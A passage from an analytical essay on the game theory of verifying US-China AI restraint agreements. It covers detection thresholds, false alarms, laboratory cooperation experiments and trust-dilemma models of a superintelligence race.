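| Koopmanschap and Barten: about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Smallest site that inspectors could usually find if nobody hid it | Chance of detection per period under concealment, false alarms and time to detection |
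| Epoch AI: public evidence of 19% to 45% of smuggled chips at the upper and median estimates | Share of diverted chips that left public evidence over several years | A yearly rate, the location of the chips and the effect of treaty inspections |
| Plan A: 98.5% of existing chips | Expert estimate of how many chips tracing would locate | Chance of finding the rest and how long it would take |
| Kimpson and colleagues: at least 87% in a day against the strongest disguise tested | Detection at a known site with a meter, in simulations | Tests at real sites and the chance that a violator would use such a site |
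| Seferis and Fist: likely feasible | Expert judgement about workloads on cloud services | Detection and false alarm rates |

The most important omission is that violators choose their method. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of violations at metered sites each year but only 8% at hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would use a hidden site, so the relevant p is 8%, which is too low in the running example. Averaging the two figures would overstate p. More accurate meters would not raise p until inspectors became better at finding hidden sites.

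A minimum detectable size does not directly give a probability of detection either. If a site is too small for satellites to recognise, photographing it every month will not help. Inspectors would need other evidence that could emerge over time, such as a tip from an employee or a discrepancy in sales records, and they would have to estimate how often such evidence appears.

Time to detection also depends on when the violation begins. According to Epoch AI, data centres start operating in stages over months or years, and satellite images can show when builders clear the land, put on roofs and finish construction. Inspectors could therefore discover a new site before any prohibited research started. In Gan's main example, a visible construction period of 12 months would raise the chance of timely detection from 32% to 54%, with the rate of findings unchanged. Inspectors would not get this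 extra time if a state moved chips into an existing building.

To estimate the delay in a model, inspectors would also need to know how long it takes to confirm a suspicious sign and persuade a government to act on it. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but do not specify the response. They also do not consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home.

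### Proving a negative

Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no secret project, even if they find no evidence of one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has such a project. After a year without findings, this estimate should fall to 11% if inspectors had a 50% chance of finding such a project, and to 2% if they had a 90% chance. If they had an 11% chance, which is enough to deter cheating in the running example, the estimate should fall only to 18%. The government would then learn little from a clean report, even if it had good theoretical reasons to expect compliance.

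Daley argues that this remaining uncertainty can make verification problems reinforce each other. Political opponents of an agreement can cite it to demand more access, and any limits on that access, meant to protect secrets, then create new doubt. A technical improvement might therefore fail to settle the political argument.

Daley's example is an agreement more modest than a pause. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it, but could continue to develop more capable systems. An international secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. This would reduce the risk of surprise. Daley considers the agreement plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last, because otherwise the leader would have little reason to give warning. Verification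 cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

### Worst cases and definitions

Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn AI researchers against treating all nuclear verification as one model. The IAEA checks whether states' civilian programmes remain civilian, while arms control treaties let states check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. Mutual AI restraint is closer to arms control, so its designers cannot simply adopt the IAEA's targets. Panda and McKeon also point out that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones.

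They advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking, because uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can encourage harmful reactions. Such thinking can also make an agreement seem impossible to verify. In the earlier example of a secret project facing four inspections, each inspection needs a 9% chance of detecting the project if winning is worth 3.2, but a 65% chance if winning is worth 100. Negotiators who always assumed the larger prize would reject monitoring that might be more than adequate.

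Pessimistic assumptions are still useful for testing a design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes them about both technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. Governments can have more confidence in a verification system that works under such assumptions, but if it fails, they need to ask how likely the assumptions are before giving up on an agreement.

Panda and McKeon describe definitions and procedures as annoying but critical. In an AI agreement, these would directly affect error rates. The meter in Kimpson and colleagues' study detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some permitted workloads also produce. If a treaty banned training but allowed inference, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. They would only have to read the meter if the treaty instead limited a site's total power use, but that limit would also restrict harmless work.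 Daley's proposal would also need precise rules on which chips to count and when several smaller runs amount to one large run.

Panda and McKeon also recommend starting technical work before an agreement seems politically likely. A nuclear precedent is the pair of Joint Verification Experiments in 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Similar trials for AI could use mock violations at real data centres. If inspectors found all of 29 independent mock violations, this would show with 95% confidence that they could detect at least 90% of violations of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that their false alarm rate was below 1% would take 299 inspections of honest sites with no false alarms.

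## Laboratory tests: do people cooperate when the threshold is met?

Even when monitoring meets the threshold, restraint and racing are both equilibria, so the models don't determine whether rivals would choose restraint. Economists have studied this choice by paying people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in laboratories, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, the discount factor and the quality of monitoring.

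An experiment cannot go on forever, so after each round a computer randomly continues or ends the game. The probability of another round serves as δ. When a game ends, the players start a new one with other partners, which lets them learn from experience.

### When restraint is an equilibrium

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested 266 undergraduates at New York University, who earned $25.95 on average. Monitoring was perfect. In the notation used here, T was 50 points, R was 25 and S was 12. The experimenters used six combinations of C and δ, and each student played 23 to 77 games under one of them.

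| C | δ | Lowest δ at which restraint is an equilibrium | Lowest δ under the stricter condition below | Players who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 85% |

In the first combination, restraint was not an equilibrium, and the students learned to defect. After about 110 decisions, only 5.5% of them cooperated at the start of a new game. In the other five combinations, restraint was an equilibrium, yet only about half of the equally experienced students cooperated. Practice did not reliably increase cooperation. In eight of the 15 sessions with these combinations, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first.

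Other laboratories have found the same pattern. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. In the first round of their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not.

### The risk of being exploited

The equilibrium condition assumes that each side is sure the other will comply. A player who is unsure must also consider S, the payoff from holding back alone. Economists have therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call risk dominance. Suppose a player thinks that its rival is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to race in every period. With perfect monitoring, following the grim trigger is at least as good as always racing when

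C/(1 − δ) + S + δR/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ) + R/(1 − δ).

The left side adds the payoffs from the grim trigger against the two kinds of rival, and the right side does the same for racing. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T + R − S − C)/(T − S).

In the running example this is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the equilibrium condition alone.

The stricter condition predicts behaviour better. Among the experienced students in the 2011 experiment, 22% cooperated when their game met only the equilibrium condition and 71% when it met both. One treatment in the survey shows how much S can matter. It had the same temptation ratio as the running example and a δ of 0.75, but S was −15 on that example's scale instead of 0, so a player who cooperated alone lost far more. Restraint was still an equilibrium at that δ, but the stricter condition required 0.9, and by the seventh game almost nobody cooperated.

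Even meeting the stricter condition does not ensure cooperation. In the 2011 experiment, only 39% of players cooperated in the first round when C was 48 and δ was 0.5, although this combination met both conditions. The survey found high cooperation only when δ was well above the stricter minimum. For example, in two treatments with a δ of 0.875, 86% of players cooperated in the seventh game when the minimum was 0.4, and about a third did when it was 0.8.

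The survey also contains regressions that relate cooperation to the payoffs and δ. For the running example with δ = 0.9 and perfect monitoring, they predict that 63% of players would cooperate at the start of their seventh game and 75% at the start of their fifteenth. A quarter of experienced players would therefore still begin by racing, even though δ is far above both minimums.

We can extend the stricter condition to monitoring that misses some violations. A side that complies until an alarm sounds, against a rival that always races, receives S in each period before the alarm and R afterwards. If the player again gives equal weight to both kinds of rival, and there are no false alarms, the minimum detection probability becomes

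p ≥ (g + ℓ)(1 − δ)/δ, where ℓ = (R − S)/(C − R).

The new term, ℓ, is the loss per period from holding back alone, divided by the loss from a return to racing. In the running example ℓ is 0.5, so at δ = 0.9 the minimum rises from 11% to 17%. If S were −15, the minimum would be 100%. All the experiments behind the stricter condition used perfect monitoring, so they do not test this version of it.

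### Noisier evidence

Other experiments varied the quality of monitoring. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students at Ohio State University play with T = 28, C = 25, R = 16, S = 15 and δ = 0.9. In most treatments, both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. This number averaged 20 if both cooperated and 18 if one defected. The experimenters added random noise to it, much as changes in demand disturb the price in Green and Porter's cartel model.

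The false-alarm formula from the cartel model applies here with g = 1/3, so restraint can be an equilibrium only if an alarm is more than 1.33 times as likely under a violation as under compliance, however patient the players are. With high noise, no cut-off gives a ratio above 1.22, so restraint cannot be an equilibrium. The last two columns of the table show the share of the gains from cooperation that players could obtain in the best symmetric equilibrium and the share they did obtain, where 0% means racing throughout and 100% means unbroken cooperation.

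| Noise in the public number | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest likelihood ratio of an alarm | Theoretical maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (choices visible) | 0 | – | 100% | 85% |
| Low | 1.4 | 7.4 | 95% | 77% |
| Medium | 5.7 | 1.65 | 49% | 70% |
| High | 14.1 | 1.22 | 0% | 47% |
| No number shown | – | 1 | 0% | 27% |

Noisier monitoring reduced cooperation, but by less than the theory predicts. Players obtained less than the theoretical maximum when monitoring was good and more than it when monitoring was poor. Players in the high-noise treatment obtained 47%, compared with 42% for players who met a new partner in every round and so had no future together to protect. That difference was not statistically significant, so the 47% is not evidence that the noisy number helped players. The payoffs were also unusually favourable to cooperation, because a player who cooperated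 alone got only one point less than in a race.

As players gained experience from game to game, payoffs rose in the three treatments where restraint could be an equilibrium and fell in those where it could not, consistent with the threshold.

In the partnership model, responding faster can weaken cooperation. A related experiment, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long players had to wait before changing their output, while showing them only a noisy price. Quick reactions normally help firms collude, but this advantage disappeared when monitoring was imperfect.

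### How players respond to alarms

The threshold formulas assume that every alarm starts a race, but players in laboratory experiments are often slower to retaliate. Economists call a strategy lenient if it does not punish the first bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after a punishment.

In most treatments of a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight. Both players saw the resulting action but not the intended one. This resembles a laboratory accidentally exceeding an agreed limit more than an inspector misreading an instrument. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the players could still sustain cooperation. Strategies that began by cooperating and were lenient or forgiving described about 74% of behaviour with errors, compared with 47% in a treatment without errors. The grim trigger accounted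 for 5% of behaviour with errors.

These percentages are estimates, because experimenters see only choices and infer the strategies behind them, and the results depend on which strategies they consider. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the same data and added a strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) but can be part of an equilibrium. Payback accounted for most of the behaviour that the original analysis had attributed to tit-for-tat.

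*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping expected payoffs the same. In the 2015 working paper, 206 participants played with δ = 0.9. In the public and private treatments, the signal about each choice was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, but each saw only the signal about the other's choice under private monitoring.

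| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round, last four games | Cooperation in all rounds, last four games |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, 10% errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, 10% errors | 61% | 46% |

Errors therefore did not reduce cooperation, and leniency helps to explain why. If both players had responded to the first bad public signal by racing permanently, they could have expected only 37% of the gains from unbroken cooperation. The common cooperative strategies were lenient under both kinds of noisy monitoring but not under perfect monitoring. Players were less forgiving under private monitoring than under public.

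Leniency works well when signals are as accurate as these. If a violation triggers an alarm 90% of the time, a rival that waits for two alarms in a row will still respond quickly to continued cheating. At a detection probability of 11%, two consecutive periods of cheating would produce two alarms only about 1% of the time. Two governments that behaved like these players would deter very little, even though 11% is sufficient under the grim-trigger formula.

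When monitoring was private, many players ignored a first bad signal but reacted after two or three. This is more encouraging than the theory, in which a government has reason to ignore an alarm that only it has seen. However, the experimenters showed both players the full record of choices and signals after each game, so players could learn how often others had actually cheated. Governments rarely get such a record. Accuracy also matters when monitoring is private. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, described in the survey, 78% of players cooperated in the first round when private signals were right 90% of the time, but only 44% did when they were right 60% of the time. The 44% is about what one would predict from the survey's data for people who play such a game only once.

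### Experiments about AI

Two experiments from 2026 are closer to AI in subject, although neither varied the chance of detecting a violation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 online participants play companies that repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied shared it. However, Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who finished first or tied would lose all its earnings from the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

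In each round, two Unsafe players earned more than two Safe ones, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma. Over a race of average length, with the prize and the risk included, two players who were always Safe could expect about 59 points each, compared with about 61, 27 or 7 for two who were always Unsafe, depending on the maximum risk. Yet participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypothesis.

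Players responded most strongly to the rival's last choice, and were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from an unplanned analysis, and the effect was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If this effect is real, the temptation to cheat may change during an agreement as one side gains or loses ground, whereas the basic model keeps it constant. The players could always see each other's choices and positions, so the experiment doesn't test how people react to a secret advance.

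Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people at two British universities, most of whom played against the AI model GPT-5.2. Monitoring was perfect and δ was 0.8, above both the minimum for cooperation to be an equilibrium (0.35) and the stricter minimum (0.65). Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in only 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with one chat before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less.

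The AI in this experiment was an opponent, not a technology that the players had agreed to limit, so the finding about communication is more relevant. Rivals negotiating a treaty can talk first, which most of the earlier experiments did not allow. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a separate minimum δ for players who can talk before choosing their strategies, and finds it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

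Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish a partner who defected only about half the time. If governments behaved similarly, only half of detected violations would lead to a response, and the minimum detection probability in the running example at δ = 0.9 would double from 11% to 22%.

### From students to governments

A government that misjudges a partner might lose its security, far more than the few cents a student loses in an experiment. Higher stakes could make a government think more carefully, but they could also make it less willing to risk being exploited. Governments decide through ministries, legislatures and military staffs, whose members may disagree about the payoffs. Governments also have expert advice and can write down in advance how they will respond to a violation. It is hard to tell whether these differences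 would make cooperation more or less likely overall.

The experiments differ more clearly from an AI agreement in how much practice the players get. Students often played dozens of games, and the threshold predicted their behaviour well only after practice. In the first game, the survey found cooperation rates of 51% where cooperation was an equilibrium and 34% where it was not, a gap less than half as large as in the seventh game. Two governments would negotiate their first agreement on frontier AI without such practice, and an early failure might leave no chance to try again.

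The experiments still show that meeting the monitoring threshold does not guarantee cooperation, even under conditions much simpler than those of a treaty. The students knew the payoffs and the chance of another round, and in many treatments they saw every violation. A government would have to estimate all three, so it has even less reason to assume that its rival will choose restraint just because restraint is an equilibrium.

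The experiments are too simple to show how accurate a treaty's monitoring must be. Cooperation rates depend on payoffs the experimenters chose, and nobody has measured the corresponding payoffs for the United States or China. Players also usually received a signal about every choice, often one that was 90% accurate, whereas inspectors looking for a hidden data centre might find nothing for years. The direction of the effects is more likely than their size to hold for a treaty. Across many payoffs and laboratories, people cooperated more when the future mattered more and when they had less to lose from trusting a partner who cheated.

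## Comparing the cases and using a threshold in verification design

The table below compares the minimum accuracies in the different models, which range from 11% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. The pause model's row uses Gan's payoffs. The other rows use either the running example's payoffs or payoffs with the same one-gamble threshold, κ = 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy required in the example | Punishment | Assumption that matters most | What puts the threshold out of reach |
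|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic repeated game | 11% per period | Permanent race | A violator that escapes detection is back where it started | A discount factor below κ |
| Cartel model | 21% per period, with 5% false alarms | Race, permanent or for a fixed time | Both sides see every alarm and respond to it | Alarms less than 1 + g times as likely under a violation as under compliance |
| Partnership model with a slow response | 0.17 findings a year, with a two-year delay | Permanent race after the delay | The yearly gain from cheating stays constant | A delay of more than 6.6 years |
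| Arms control model | 11% per period, which requires access to 15% of sites | End of the deal, then an arms race or war | Exposure grows steadily with access | The access needed for deterrence is more than the inspected side can safely allow |
| Decisive lead | 50% before the project succeeds, or 16% at each of four inspections | Open race, if a finding comes in time | The violator wins for good if every inspection misses | No finding can come in time, or the prize is almost unlimited |
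| Pause model | 32% within the response window | The other side restarts its programme | Being overtaken is decisive | Monitoring costs more than restraint is worth, or a race is too dangerous to restart |

Better instruments would help most with the obstacle in the cartel model. They would not make a government more patient or speed up a slow response. In the arms control model, they help only if they reveal less about the inspected side. In every row, the punishment also hurts the side that imposes it, so deterrence fails if that side would rather do nothing than impose it.

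### One set of payoffs, two thresholds

The choice of model can matter more than the payoffs. In Gan's example, where the temptation ratio g is 0.47, deterrence requires a 32% chance of timely detection. If the same numbers are payoffs per period in the basic repeated game with δ = 0.9, a detection probability of 5% is enough.

In Gan's game, a violator makes one all-or-nothing attempt. Compared with restraint, it gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if it does not, so it breaks even when the detection probability p satisfies p × 1.5 = (1 − p) × 0.7, which gives 32%. In the repeated game, a violator gains 0.7 whether or not inspectors catch it. If they do, it also loses 1.5 in every later period, a loss with a present value of 13.5, so it breaks even at a detection probability of about 5%.

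The two figures are close to the ends of a single scale that measures the chance that an undetected violation in the repeated game produces a permanent lead. If that chance is 10%, the minimum detection probability rises from 5% to 9%. At 25%, the minimum is 15%, and at 100%, it is 35%. For an extremely patient government, the 35% falls to 32%, the same as in Gan's game.

If each yearly inspection has a 5% chance of finding a project, seven inspections have a combined 30% chance. The two models would therefore require almost the same yearly accuracy if a decisive project took seven years. If it took one year, a treaty that required only 5% accuracy would encourage cheating, because a secret advance would be worth about 3.1 on average and restraint only 2.5.

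### Which game the two sides are playing

All of these thresholds assume that a secret advance is worth more than mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from racing advocates' own assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat major armies would also be extremely dangerous to its own developers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their country.

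Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint even to a successful secret advance. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. These make both the temptation ratio and the minimum detection probability negative, so deterrence requires no monitoring. A government would still race if it expected its rival to race, because R is greater than S.

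Monitoring then serves to reassure. Let x be the probability, in a government's judgement, that its rival is complying. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

xC + (1 − x)S ≥ xT + (1 − x)R,

which rearranges to

x ≥ (R − S)/[(C − T) + (R − S)].

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a government needs to be only 11% confident that its rival is complying, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They expect it mainly to build initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the agreement. Evidence could come from sources such as satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and the chips themselves.

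Other payoffs can require much more confidence. If T were 9 and S were −20, with C and R unchanged, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each government would need to be 95% confident. Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* also requires high confidence. A government close to building superintelligence sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that its rival will build it if the government holds back. Both outcomes are equally bad, so the government builds unless it is at least 90% confident in its rival's restraint. If the rival's project would already be under way, a clean inspection report could provide that confidence only if inspectors had at least a 56% chance of finding such a project. Reassurance can therefore require better monitoring than deterrence would in a prisoner's dilemma.

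The argument for modelling the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that fear of AI and the desire to control it may grow together. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that governments alarmed enough to consider a treaty would also realise that a lag of months could become permanent. Breaking out of an agreement would then be too tempting.

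The post's reply is a simple model in which losing the race is as bad as winning is good, neither side gains or loses if both hold back, and whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control is below 10% and a trust dilemma when it is higher. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50%. The crossover does not depend on how bad losing the race is.

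We can extend this model by adding inspectors who may discover a secret project in time to restore an even race. The table assumes that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of losing control, as a government sees it | Minimum chance of timely detection |
|---|---|
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 8% | 22% |
| 10% or more | none needed for deterrence |

Two governments could therefore agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still require very different levels of monitoring to deter, because a government confident in its own engineers would be harder to deter than a more worried rival.

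The gap between the two sides also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under the paper's formulas, when the winner takes everything, the two sides are equal and technological uncertainty is low, racing is the best choice for both if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each side would pause even if the other raced.

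Suppose instead that one side has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. Better detection would not deter the laggard, because the leader would not resume racing even if it discovered the violation. Gan's pause model has the same problem when a race is too dangerous to restart. The agreement would need another penalty, such as sanctions.

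*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a more pessimistic model. In it, when the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect a state's decision to race. Verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. This fits the earlier result that a violator close to success is harder to deter, because fewer inspections remain.

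Ranking the outcomes is not enough to determine how much monitoring an agreement needs. The ranking shows which game the sides are playing, but calculating the temptation ratio also requires the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, which are much harder to estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting it, warns readers to give little weight to the numbers in its tables beyond their order. The choice between the two games may also be too narrow, since *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both are usually inadequate models of how states cooperate without a higher authority.

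Inspectors have to plan before theorists agree on which game the sides are playing. If they plan for a prisoner's dilemma but the sides are in a trust dilemma, some of the monitoring will be unnecessary for deterrence, although it may still reassure both governments. If they plan for a trust dilemma but the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, one side may have a good reason to cheat. The first mistake is usually less dangerous, unless the extra inspections expose so much that one side refuses to sign.

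### A worked specification

Suppose two governments plan a yearly review, after which any alarm starts a permanent race, and ask their advisers how accurate the inspections must be. In the cartel model, the minimum is (1 + g)q + g(1 − δ)/δ. The advisers disagree about the inputs, so they use ranges. The temptation ratio g runs from 0.5, close to Gan's value, to 3. The discount factor δ runs from 0.95 down to 0.7. A government might have a discount factor of 0.7 if it weighted next year at 95% of this year and saw a 26% chance each year that the agreement would end for outside reasons. The false alarm probability q runs from 1% to 10%.

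Each cell of the table gives the minimum detection probability per year, first with 1% false alarms and then with 10%.

| Temptation ratio g | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% to 18% | 7% to 21% | 14% to 28% | 23% to 36% |
| 1 | 7% to 25% | 13% to 31% | 27% to 45% | 45% to 63% |
| 2 | 14% to 41% | 25% to 52% | 53% to 80% | 89% to over 100% |
| 3 | 20% to 56% | 37% to 73% | 79% to over 100% | over 100% |

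The minimum runs from 4% to well above 100%. A minimum above 100% means that even perfect inspections would not deter cheating. The temptation ratio (g) and the discount factor (δ) account for most of the range. With g = 1, δ = 0.9 and a false alarm probability (q) of 5%, the minimum is 21%. Either raising g to 3 or lowering δ to 0.7 increases it to 53%, while doubling q increases it only to 31%.

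False alarms raise the minimum more when the temptation to cheat is higher. At g = 0.5, each percentage point of false alarms adds 1.5 points to the minimum, but at g = 3 it adds 4.

Engineers can test the false alarm probability, but nobody can directly measure the two inputs that matter most, the temptation ratio and how much a government cares about the future. Further technical work would narrow the range in each cell without showing which cell applies. Negotiators can still influence the temptation ratio through the treaty's terms, for example by choosing a limit that makes a secret advance less valuable. They have less influence over the second input.

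### Combining several weak sources of evidence

An inspectorate might have no single method that is good enough. Suppose, using invented rates, that tips from employees catch 10% of violations each year, audits of chip inventories catch 15%, and satellite images catch 20%. Each method produces a false alarm in 2% of years. If the methods are independent, all three miss a violation with probability 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.61, so at least one catches it 39% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

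With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, that false alarm rate requires a detection probability of 23%, which the combined system exceeds by 16 percentage points. Satellite images alone would also pass, because their lower false alarm rate requires only 15%, but their margin would be five points. Tips alone would not meet the threshold.

Adding another method does not always help. A fourth method that caught 4% of violations, also with 2% false alarms, would raise the overall detection probability by about 2.4 points but the minimum needed for deterrence by 3.8. It would have to catch at least 6% of violations to be worth including. Requiring two methods to agree before sounding an alarm would be worse. It would almost eliminate false alarms, but at least two of the original three methods would catch the same violation only 6% of the time, about half of what deterrence would require.

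The 39% depends on the methods failing independently, but one precaution may defeat several of them. A small project inside a military base might have no civilian employees to report it, use chips that never appeared in an inventory, and look ordinary from above. The next table keeps each method's detection rate the same and changes only how much their failures overlap.

| Relationship between the three methods | Chance that at least one catches a violation in the first year |
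|---|---|
| Independent | 39% |
| Half of violations are invisible to all three | 33% |
| Three quarters of violations are invisible to all three | 24% |
| Satellites catch everything that the other two catch | 20% |

In the last row, the system falls below the 23% minimum, although no method has become less accurate. (If the false alarms overlapped in the same way, the minimum would fall too, to 15%, and the system would pass.)

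Repeated cheating makes the overlap more damaging. The basic threshold assumes that inspectors have a fresh chance of finding a violation in every period, but a site that was invisible last year will probably be invisible this year. Suppose half of all secret sites are permanently invisible and inspectors have a 66% chance each year of finding each of the others. In the running example, without false alarms, a government that builds a site of unknown visibility and keeps cheating can expect a payoff of about 33, compared with 30 from complying. Cheating is still the better choice, even though the first-year detection probability of 33% is three times the 11% minimum. Inspectors would gain more from a method that could find the invisible sites than from another satellite with the same blind spot.

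### Turning the result into requirements

A requirement such as "inspectors must detect 23% of violations" should also specify the kind and size of violation, the period, the false alarm probability and how hard the violator tries to hide. It should state the assumptions about the two governments too, because a system that is adequate for one can be inadequate for the other. The three independent methods would deter a government with a temptation ratio of up to 1.9 if its discount factor were 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.8 the limit would fall to 1.1, and with 0.7 it would fall to 0.7. Each government could compare these limits with its own view of its rival, so the two would not have to agree on a single estimate.

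The inspectors' own error rates are uncertain too. If they found eight of 20 mock violations in a trial, their estimated detection rate would be 40%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 64%, so the trial would not show that they met a 23% minimum. If they found 39 of 100, the interval would run from 29% to 49%, and even the lower end would be above the minimum. A wider margin would also help with mistrust, since the stricter condition from the laboratory experiments raised the minimum in the running example from 11% to 17%.

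Governments that want protection from a rival they cannot deter need a separate detection target. Suppose a secret project takes two years and can be stopped if it is found at any point in that time. The three methods would have a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a detection probability of 68% a year, about three times the deterrence minimum. If a treaty stated only one number, it would be unclear whether the number was meant for deterrence or protection, and a government might sign in the mistaken belief that it was protected.

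Monitoring can be less accurate if the response to a violation is faster. For a government with g = 2 and δ = 0.7, yearly inspections without false alarms would have to catch 86% of violations. If the inspectors reported every six months and the other side responded at once, each report would need only a 39% chance of catching a violation, or 63% over a year. In the running example, an extra year before the response would raise the minimum detection rate only from 11% to 14%.

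These figures also help decide how long an investigation can take. Suppose the inspectorate investigates every alarm from the three methods before either side responds, dismissing 90% of false alarms and mistakenly dismissing 10% of true ones. The detection probability falls from 39% to 35%, but the false alarm probability falls from 6% to 0.6%, and the minimum drops from 23% to 12%. If the investigation took a year, the minimum would rise by only about three points, so investigating would still be worthwhile. But it would finish too late against a project that could produce a decisive lead within a year. The treaty could then allow a temporary and reversible response, such as suspending some limits, while the investigation continued.

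The parties would have to recalculate the requirements as technology changed. Because the response window shrinks during a pause, Gan proposes setting deadlines that change with the date, scheduling an earlier end to the pause, or adding safeguards.

Progress in safety research could also raise the monitoring requirement. In the extended model of losing control, reducing the perceived risk from 8% to 5% raises the minimum chance of timely detection from 22% to 53%, because a secret advance looks safer. Gan's model gives a different result because its safety research makes the pause itself safer, and the follower abandons the shared research if the agreement fails. Negotiators would need to ask whether a new safety method improved restraint more than cheating.

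### Why a threshold is not a forecast

A verification system could meet all of these requirements and still fail to prevent a race. The payoffs are assumptions, racing remains an equilibrium, and in laboratory experiments many people raced even when restraint was also an equilibrium. Governments may also not reason as the models assume. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, theories of rational choice may help to predict and explain what people do, or advise them on what to do. A monitoring threshold is better suited to giving advice. Negotiators can use it to see what would have to be true for cheating to have a lower expected payoff than restraint.

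Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, views game theory as a study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and rejects prediction as the field's purpose. On this view, a good model describes a situation as the decision makers perceive it, which may differ from the physical facts. For inspectors, this means that deterrence depends on the detection probability a government believes it faces. If the three methods would catch 39% of violations but a government thought they would catch 20%, it would see a good reason to cheat. Public trials could correct that belief, but they might also show a violator which methods to avoid.

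A model has to be specific to be useful in this way. Snidal (1985), in *The Game Theory of International Politics*, contrasts models with metaphors and analogies. Calling AI development an arms race is a metaphor until someone specifies the choices, the payoffs and what each side can observe. The conclusions then have to follow from the assumptions, and some may be unexpected. One such result in the basic model is that the accuracy needed for deterrence does not depend on S, the payoff to a victim of cheating.

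Snidal argues that anyone who wants to understand states, as well as predict them, must study how rational they are and where that rationality ends. He is replying to economists who argue that it does not matter whether people really calculate, as long as they behave as if they did.

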